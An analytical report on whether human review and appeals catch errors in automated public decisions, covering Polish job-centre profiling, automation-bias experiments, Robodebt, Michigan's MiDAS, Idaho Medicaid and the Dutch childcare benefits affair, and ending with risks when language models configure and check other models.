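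Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's choice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry described the profile as advice but also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way.

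It is tempting to conclude that the clerks were rubber-stamping mistakes, but the override rate can't show this by itself. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f the share of right outputs that they override. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and very different offices can have the same rate. Here are three invented ones, each with 1,000 profiles and ten overrides. We assume that overriding a wrong profile always puts it right.

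| Office | Wrong profiles | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong profiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 200 | 6 | 4 | 198 |

The clerks in office A catch every mistake and make none. Those in office B miss 95% of the mistakes, and those in office C also make some of their own. To tell these offices apart, somebody has to find out which profiles were wrong, for instance by having other clerks assess a random sample of people without seeing the computer's choice.

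In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the Polish algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note that restricted access often keeps outsiders from knowing whether a statistical model was correctly applied or used reliable data. A wrong profile is also harder to define than a wrong income figure, because a profile partly reflects a decision about who deserves help. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) trace the backstage decisions behind the algorithm's development, which a clerk looking at one person's profile can't correct.

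Even so, Poland was probably more like office B than office A. The clerks mentioned a lack of time and a fear of their supervisors, which they would have had no reason to do if they had overridden so few profiles because they agreed with the rest. They also had an incentive to accept the computer's profiles, because they could blame the computer for a bad one but had to defend their own judgement when they overrode a profile. The SweetREX form created a similar incentive by asking reviewers to write more if they disagreed with a proposed deletion.

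### Do people defer to machines in particular?

Experiments suggest that people often follow a model's output for reasons other than automation bias, although automation bias would explain the Polish figures. In work published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to judge teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which contradicted other evidence the participants had. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second study had the same result.

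This is good evidence against the idea that people are especially deferential to computers, but weaker evidence that they review a computer's output well. If 60% of people follow bad advice from an algorithm and 60% follow the same advice from an expert, the comparison shows no automation bias, even though most people made the mistake in both cases.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice. Their third study, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which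 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it, because nobody had run the same experiment on the same officials before the scandal. These experiments are therefore some evidence that people in general follow advice selectively, but not proof that civil servants do.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

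An officer like this will reject some of the system's mistakes, but mostly those that surprise her. If a system wrongly recommends 20 searches, and 15 of them are in streets she already considers suspicious, she might stop only the other five. She might also reject a correct recommendation that goes against her prejudices, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that a fair model will correct a biased official.

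### Advice from a fair model and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review more directly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make sensitive decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The reviewers were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias.

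The participants' choices reflected their own preferences about as much with an AI as without one, so they hadn't simply handed over their decisions. But exercising their own judgement didn't make them any more likely to resist the worse system. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is some of the best evidence available, because the sample is large and the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work. Its main weakness here is that bank staff and recruiters aren't public officials, who may have stricter duties to explain themselves.

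A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad can do more harm than one who accepts everything. With the symbols from the Polish example, and a decision that is simply yes or no, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to reduce the total number of mistakes. If they override 5% of both, then out of 1,000 cases they correct 5 of the 100 mistakes and spoil 45 of the 900 right decisions, so the total rises from 100 to 140. The Commission's experiment compared whole systems instead of individual right and wrong outputs, so we can't get either override rate from it. But its result is a reason to measure both rates before assuming that human review can only help.

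HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that researchers at the University of Washington also found that people's hiring choices reflected the bias in the advice they received. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without any recommendation and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The researchers simulated the advice to control the amount of bias, which they based on their 2024 study of three common AI systems. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, which makes the bias easy to measure but left participants with nothing in those four applications to show that a recommendation was wrong. An official has a better chance of catching a mistake when the file contains evidence against the model's output, such as a contradictory payslip.

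Reviewing a language model's draft involves more than accepting or rejecting a score. Suppose a draft regulation comes with an explanation that makes 200 factual claims, two of them false. An official who has time to check 20 claims chosen at random has about a 19% chance of checking at least one false one. She can improve her chances by starting with the claims that look doubtful, but a language model's mistakes often look as plausible as the rest of its text. She also can't find omissions by checking only the claims the text makes.

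### Endoscopists without their software

Some evidence from medicine now supports Bainbridge's claim that people lose skills when a machine does the work. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

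The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

With the software on, the rate was 25.3%. An evaluation that began after the software arrived would show an improvement from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the doctors had been finding more adenomas before they had it. An agency could make the same mistake if it tested its model by comparing officials who use it with officials who are temporarily working without it. A fair test would compare officials' work with the model to their work before it was introduced.

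However, this was an observational study, so doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have been less careful. The rate fell most in the centres that had started highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

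A later Norwegian trial didn't find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the software. Their rate was 36.3% afterwards, but the improvement almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between the individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

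Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear after the software is removed. If so, the cause may be reduced attention more than lost knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and motivated without it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival camps. The evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal.

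It is hard to say how far this carries over to offices. A doctor has to spot a small growth on video within minutes, while a caseworker can read a page twice. But the Polish doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies unaided in the second period, which is far more practice than an official gets if a model decides nearly every case. The studies don't show that caseworkers lose their skills, but they give agencies good reason to measure how well staff decide cases on their own before installing a model, because they can't collect that information later.

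### Should the law require a human reviewer?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight give people a task that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He said the rules also make flawed algorithms seem legitimate, because an agency can answer any criticism of a model by pointing to the official who checks it.

In office B, 200 of 1,000 profiles are wrong, and review removes only 10 of those mistakes. If a legislator complains about the algorithm, the ministry can still truthfully reply that a clerk reviews every profile and is allowed to change it. The legislator might then let the system continue. Without the clerks, the ministry might have had to improve the algorithm or give it up. Green would therefore make agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can actually oversee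 it in the way proposed.

Defenders of human review reply that it works if officials have enough time, information that doesn't come from the model, and the authority to reject the model's output. They also want it to do more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. An applicant may reasonably want to speak to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the model. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) discusses using human judgement during a system's design as well as when it is running. A designer who notices that a questionnaire leaves out childcare can fix it for every applicant, but a clerk reviewing one file can't.

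The reply is partly right, but the evidence for its conditions is uneven. Giving reviewers more time is sensible, since they can't find mistakes in files they haven't read. But the evidence for it comes mainly from what the Polish clerks reported, because none of these experiments compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones.

Officials seem to need independent information to catch a model's mistakes, but having it doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiments about teachers, participants had evidence against the prediction, and some still followed it more readily when it fitted a stereotype. An agency could have officials write down their own decision before they see the model's. This would reveal disagreements but not the mistakes that the official and the model share, which the police experiment suggests officials are most likely to let through.

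Officials also need to be able to use their authority to refuse in practice. Polish clerks had this authority but hardly used it, so an agency would need to protect officials who override the model in good faith and not require more justification for overriding it than for accepting it. Explanations, a commonly proposed remedy, had no effect on the police officers' trust. The clearest improvement in these experiments came from changing the model, when the Commission's fair system reduced gender bias. This supports Green's view that a reviewer is a poor substitute for a better model.

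An agency can find out whether its reviewers help by planting mistakes among the decisions they check. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, but an agency could run the test for a week and tell its staff afterwards. Suppose it mixes 50 wrong decisions with 950 right ones, and its reviewers override 30 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones. They have caught 60% of the mistakes but added 19 new ones, so the total has fallen only from 50 to 39. If they had caught just 10 and still added 19, the total would have risen to 59, which is worse than having no review.

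## What happened when people tried to contest automated decisions?

When an official misses a model's mistake, the person affected can still contest the decision, at least in theory. Hundreds of thousands of people in Australia, Michigan, Idaho and the Netherlands had reason to try after agencies used software to demand money back, accuse people of fraud or cut their services. Their experience helps test the argument that models become too complex to question, because we can look at what stopped people from getting the mistakes corrected.

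### Robodebt's averages

Australians who did paid work while on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on those earnings. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's income for the year evenly over all the fortnights and compared this average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked her for evidence that she hadn't under-reported her income, and demanded repayment if she couldn't provide it.

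Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The tax office correctly records A$26,000 for the year, and the software turns this into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the department seems to have overpaid her by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$450, each fortnight. The false debt is

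13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

If her neighbour really had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, but told the department she earned nothing while claiming benefit for the last 13 fortnights, the neighbour would owe A$5,850. Both women would have A$26,000 on their tax records, so nobody could tell from the annual total alone which one had been honest. The department could reasonably have used the average to decide whose payslips to check, but it treated the average as proof of a debt whenever someone failed to disprove it.

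Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, identified averaging as a key flaw. According to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he warned about it in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that".

### Old payslips as the only defence

People generally needed payslips for the fortnights in question to contest a debt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that this made many of the debts "effectively uncontestable", because the scheme had reversed the burden of proof. The department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. If she didn't have them, the department could take the money from her future benefits, tax refund or bank account.

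The burden also explains how the department could raise so many debts so cheaply. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the total at A$1.763 billion or more, demanded unlawfully from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. If each person spent three hours looking for payslips, they would have spent about 1.3 million hours in total. The department would have noticed the cost of that work if it had had to collect the payslips itself.

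Some people won their challenges. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the averaging system was unlawful. He told The Canberra Times (*Like reading your own obituary*) that he had known he was right almost from the beginning and that it was "a simple issue". The tribunal made numerous decisions against averaging, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts could not be legally enforced.

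Winning an appeal against a Robodebt decision did not change the rule behind it. The scheme reached an average of about 8,000 new people a month, far more than a tribunal could help one at a time. Other people also had difficulty learning from the tribunal's decisions. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, recommended a system for publishing important first-instance decisions on social security and another for bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

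### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers had found the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the version they were preparing for Cabinet claimed that it wouldn't. It also didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the department would assess income the same way as before. Ministers approved it that month as part of a package that they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

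By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during the inquiry.

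Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of his power. The scheme ended after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, about five years after the in-house lawyers gave similar advice.

A tribunal member or a lawyer who had read the statute could explain Robodebt's mistake in a few sentences, so nobody needed to understand a difficult model to stop the scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commissioner's dismay at the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. It also records her disappointment that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

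### A second settlement in 2025

The government cancelled the debts that were based on averaging and refunded what people had paid. In 2021 a court also approved a class-action settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Two claimants tried to reopen the settlement in 2024, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The claimants had already known how the algorithm worked, but learning what officials knew about it won them several times the amount of the first settlement.

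A judge approved the new settlement in June 2026 and called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". People who lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further proof. People who received a false debt but lost no money to it can take A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires them to prove their losses. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028.

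One claimant objected that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford medical help, so they now lack the evidence to prove psychiatric harm. This is the same problem people had with payslips, though the fixed payments reduce it. People also had to register for the new settlement, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is at most three in ten of those who received an unlawful debt. The newspaper puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had expected.

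The consequences for individual officials were much milder. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. The Commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed.

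### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and decide their cases. The University of Michigan (2024) says the state wanted to make the agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The agency also used MiDAS to review claims from as early as 2007. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later admitted it had nobody checking the program's conclusions and had automatically added large fines and penalties.

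People found it difficult to contest accusations in time. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a lawsuit over wages, tax refunds and other assets that the state wrongfully seized without due process, which means a fair chance to answer first. Someone who has already lost part of her wages has less money for a lawyer. She might also have to remember why she gave a particular answer on a form six years earlier.

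The program was wrong about most of the people it accused. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says that the state acknowledged a 93% error rate among findings that no person had reviewed. A later, broader review covered all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 53,000, or 85%, of those findings.

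If 93% of the accused are innocent, then to justify accusing them all, the agency would have to believe that missing a fraud is about 13 times as bad as accusing an honest person (0.93/0.07). It's hard to imagine a legislator defending this ratio in public, especially when the accusation comes with a large fine. The agency could have learned the error rate in the first month by having staff check a few hundred findings before sending them out.

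The automatic findings lasted almost two years, but the remedy took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and Democrats in the state legislature pressed the agency to reverse the accusations. In 2017 the agency said it was refunding $20.8 million. The state kept resisting claims for damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in the summer of 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state then agreed to pay another $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the false accusations ended.

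Many of the people accused got nothing from that settlement. It covered only those whose assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015, and who met other conditions listed in the AI Incident Database. Four claimants separately sued the contractors who had designed and sold the program, and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

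MiDAS was a much bigger program than Robodebt's averaging calculation, and perhaps few people understood all of it. The agency's reviewers could find its errors without understanding it, by comparing each accusation with the claimant's file, as they eventually did for tens of thousands of cases. But the agency had arranged for this review to happen only after it punished claimants.

### Idaho's secret spreadsheet

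Idaho's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people on low incomes, gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for help at home and in the community. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, explains that an assessor asks a series of questions and types the answers into an Excel spreadsheet, which produces a dollar figure. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's weights, variables and constant, according to midpage, a legal research service. Many people's budgets then fell. Courthouse News reported that the complaint in the resulting lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, described cuts of up to 42%, which put people at serious risk of having to move into institutions.

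The state's notices gave the new amount but no reason for the change. When people asked how the state had calculated the amount, the Medicaid programme replied that the method was a trade secret.

An invented formula shows why the amount alone was so little use. Suppose the state starts with $20,000 and adds $3,000 for each point on a scale of need, so a man with 10 points gets $50,000. The next year he learns that his budget is $29,000, a cut of 42%. The state may have changed the formula to $11,000 plus $1,800 a point, which lowers everyone's budget, and then he needs to challenge the formula. Or the formula may be unchanged and an assessor may have typed 3 points instead of 10, and then he only needs to get the typing error corrected. Both explanations give exactly $29,000, so he can't tell which argument to make.

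According to the ACLU, within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit a judge ordered the state to disclose its method and told it that cutting someone's care by $20,000 a year without explanation was a blatant violation of due process. The court also barred the state from applying the cuts until the court had approved a proper notice. It rejected the state's proposed notice for failing to explain the reductions, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho (2019) recounts in a later decision. An appeals court upheld the restrictions in 2015.

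Disclosure also allowed the plaintiffs to challenge the programme itself, not only the notices. In March 2016 the state's chief federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the programme "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial extra safeguards (ACLU of Idaho, *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). A settlement the same year required the state to develop a new system with help from participants and their families.

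Building a fair replacement has been much harder than exposing the old formula. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the state has yet to put one in place, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a court carry out its orders, to speed things up. Secrecy also became a problem again. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reports that another judge ordered the state either to disclose the user's manual for its current assessment tool to people who request it in an appeal or to find a different vendor. Arkansas used an algorithm to cut disabled people's hours of home care, so such disputes aren't unique to Idaho.

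### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefit case is the most likely example of software that people couldn't understand, because the tax authority used a model that learned from data. The model gave claims a risk score, which officials used to choose which parents to check. They then applied very strict rules for recovering money.

The model's score affects which parents officials check, and the recovery rules then determine how much those parents repay. In a hypothetical case, two parents each receive €10,000 in a year, and each has lost receipts for €200. Only one gets a high score, so officials check only her. If the rules tell them to recover what she can't document, she repays €200. If the rules cancel the whole benefit because of any missing receipt, she repays €10,000, which is 50 times as much.

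If officials had chosen which parents to check by lottery, some family would still have had to repay €10,000. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not have reduced the debt of the parent they checked. She needed to contest the recovery rule, which people wrote and officials could read. The score still mattered a great deal if it led officials to check some groups more than others, but someone could have discovered that only by comparing many families, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients.

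Compensation has taken years and is still incomplete. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen. By the end of 2025, officials had finished nearly all the full assessments. According to figures given to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, about 60% of the parents whom the government recognised as victims received the minimum of €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The other 40% must have received about €56,000 on average. The government had paid over €1.7 billion in total, enough to pay the average amount to roughly 42,000 parents.

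Some parents also have claims for additional damage, which the state secretary for finance discussed in a March 2026 letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The government aims to compensate every parent financially by the end of 2027, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The document also states that for some parents and children, no sum of money can fully make up for the mistakes.

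The generous minimum has also caused a dispute. Senators asked how often compensation exceeded the harm, and the government answered with average amounts. A later letter in Officiële bekendmakingen (2026) mentions parliamentary questions that followed newspaper reports of possible overcompensation. A parent who lost €5,000 and receives €30,000 has arguably received too much. But a government that pays only for proven losses has to make tens of thousands of families find old paperwork, and will underpay those who can't. Australia's fixed payment of A$1,750 also avoids most of the paperwork, but it's so small that anyone with a serious loss has to take the slower route and prove it.

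### Complexity was rarely the main obstacle

The table gives my reading of what made each set of mistakes hard to correct.

| Case | Could people understand the rule? | What mainly kept the mistakes going |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, with a calculator | Recipients had to disprove the debts, and officials ignored or concealed legal advice |
| MiDAS | They could check each finding without understanding the program | The state punished people before anyone checked |
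| Idaho | Yes, once the state disclosed it | Secrecy, and notices without reasons |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The recovery rules, yes; the risk score, probably not | Strict recovery rules |

These cases are fairly strong evidence that people can lose the ability to contest a model even when it is simple. Weizenbaum worried about programs whose rules no one knows explicitly, but in Robodebt the lawyers had identified the rule and its legal problem before the department built the software. Danaher's worry about comprehension fits Idaho better, since people there couldn't find out how the state had calculated their budgets. But the state had used a spreadsheet, which it could have explained at any time and which a court could order it to explain.

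The cases also show that a remedy for one obstacle may do nothing about another. Disclosure helped a lot in Idaho. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can scrutinise them. If officials had done this in 2015, the ministers who approved Robodebt would have been much more likely to learn that it used averages. But by the spring of 2017, the tribunal had ruled against averaging, and publishing the formula again would have changed little. The woman with the false debt of A$5,850 needed the department to get her payslips before it demanded the money, or to stop averaging when the tribunal ruled against it.

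The software mattered even though people were to blame. Automation made it easy to accuse people and left the accused to do the harder work of finding the evidence. A simple formula can have this effect just as much as a complicated one.

The simplicity of averaging also helped people to win eventually. Carney could show that the method was wrong by reading the statute and doing some arithmetic. If the department had used a learned model to estimate each person's fortnightly earnings from their age, job and postcode, the estimates might have been more accurate on average. But a tribunal member would have found it harder to say exactly what was wrong with any one estimate. Any ruling against it would have been less certain, and so even easier to ignore for officials who were already willing to ignore clear rulings.

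Another reason to be careful with these four cases is that we know about them because somebody proved the mistakes. Mistakes are easier to prove when the rule is simple or when the program is wrong about most of the people it accuses. If a complex model wrongly refused 2% of applicants for reasons nobody could identify, and each of them assumed the refusal was correct, there would be no class action or royal commission, and the model wouldn't appear in a list like this one. The cases show that people can be unable to contest even a very simple rule, but we can learn little from them about how often complex models make mistakes that nobody discovers.

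## What changes when machines configure other machines?

In Robodebt and the other three cases, people chose the settings that caused the harm. Australian officials decided to average incomes, and Idaho changed the weights in its formula. A critic could ask who made the choice and why. This is harder when one computer system writes another's configuration (the settings, prompts, thresholds and permissions that determine how a system behaves).

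A hypothetical fraud office has enough staff to investigate 200 claims a month. Its manager installs a program that adjusts the threshold every week so that about 200 claims a month exceed it. In March the threshold is a 40% probability of fraud. By May fewer suspicious claims are coming in, so the program has lowered the threshold to 12%, and the office investigates a woman whose score is 15%. By the same calculation as before, the March threshold implies that missing a fraud is one and a half times as bad as pursuing an honest person, and the May threshold implies that it is more than seven times as bad, although no official has changed their mind about how the two errors compare.

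The manager chose the target of 200, so a person is still involved, but one step further back. Language models can move the person back further. A manager could tell an AI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps) to set up a process for reviewing claims. The agent might then write the prompts and code for other models and decide which records those models can open.

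*TRACE* (2026) contains a small example of how a bad setting spreads, using an error that researchers planted deliberately. An instruction file for a payments agent gives the limit for a routine invoice as $50,000, but the organisation's policy sets it at $25,000. The agent therefore sends a $45,000 invoice down the routine route. Two later steps fail to account for data showing that the invoice needs a procurement review and that approval is still pending. If a model had written the instruction file, the agent would have been following a limit that no person chose.

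### A repeal that passes every step

An agency could run a whole repeal programme with one model writing the prompts for the others. A selection model would pick regulations to repeal, a drafting model would write the proposals, a summary model would group the public's objections, and a final-rule model would answer them. SweetREX covered most of these steps, but with staff working between them.

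In an invented example, a regulation makes landlords test the boilers in subsidised flats every year. The statute contains only a general duty for the agency to "ensure the safe operation of heating equipment". The agency wants to find regulations that the law doesn't require, and the prompt-writing model turns this goal into an instruction to mark a section as not required unless the statute names the specific duty. The statute doesn't mention annual tests, so the selection model marks the section for repeal. The drafting model receives only this result and writes that the law does not require the tests.

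A tenants' lawyer objects that the agency can't ensure boilers are safe if nobody tests them. The summary model puts her comment with 3,000 others under "general concerns about tenant safety". The final-rule model writes in response that landlords already have good reasons to look after their boilers. Finally, the rule passes the checking model's review because it responds to every group of comments and agrees with the selection model's finding.

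The most important policy decision here was the phrase "names the specific duty". No official wrote it, and possibly none read it. If a journalist asks why the agency ended the tests, an official can point to the explanation in the final rule. But a model wrote that explanation after another model had selected the section.

### Five stages at 98%

Even very reliable models make a fairly unreliable chain. Suppose each of the five models that produce the rule is right 98% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and no model corrects an earlier one's mistake. The chance that a regulation gets through without any mistake is

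0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904,

so about 96 of every 1,000 regulations will contain one. With ten stages the chance falls to 82%, and with fifty to 36%. For the five-stage chain as a whole to be right 98% of the time, each model would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

This calculation is too pessimistic if later models repair some of the mistakes. It also treats all five models alike, although the prompt-writing model does its work once, for all the regulations, while the other four handle each regulation separately. If there is a 2% chance that it writes a prompt bad enough to spoil every case, the average is still 96 mistakes per 1,000 regulations, but the agency has a 98% chance of about 78 mistakes and a 2% chance of 1,000.

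A mistake that affects every case is at least easier to notice than 78 scattered ones, and the agency can fix it by changing one sentence. The agency can also check the prompt before using it, which takes much less time than checking 1,000 regulations, but somebody has to know that the decision is made in the prompt.

### A checker that makes the same mistakes

A checking model could improve the chain by answering each question again and alerting an official when its answer differs. It would miss a mistake only if it made the same one, but that may happen often if it is built on the same model as the one it checks, much as it may when an office answers an appeal by running its model again.

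Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. In one dataset of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In another, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

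If a drafting model and its checker are both wrong about 50 questions of the first kind, they would give the same wrong answer to about 17 of them by chance. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, they would do so on 30, and nobody would get an alert about those. This measure covers only questions that both models get wrong, so an agency can't use it to estimate how often both will be wrong about the same question.

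An agency might respond by buying its checker from a different company, which probably helps only a little. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second, after allowing for factors such as accuracy. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. An agency still shouldn't choose a less accurate checker to get more independence, because it would make more mistakes overall. But the agency can't assume that two highly accurate models will make independent errors.

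When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same wrong answer itself. The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each interviewing its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject. Even so, someone who seeks a second decision from an office using a different model may find it much less independent of the first than she expects.

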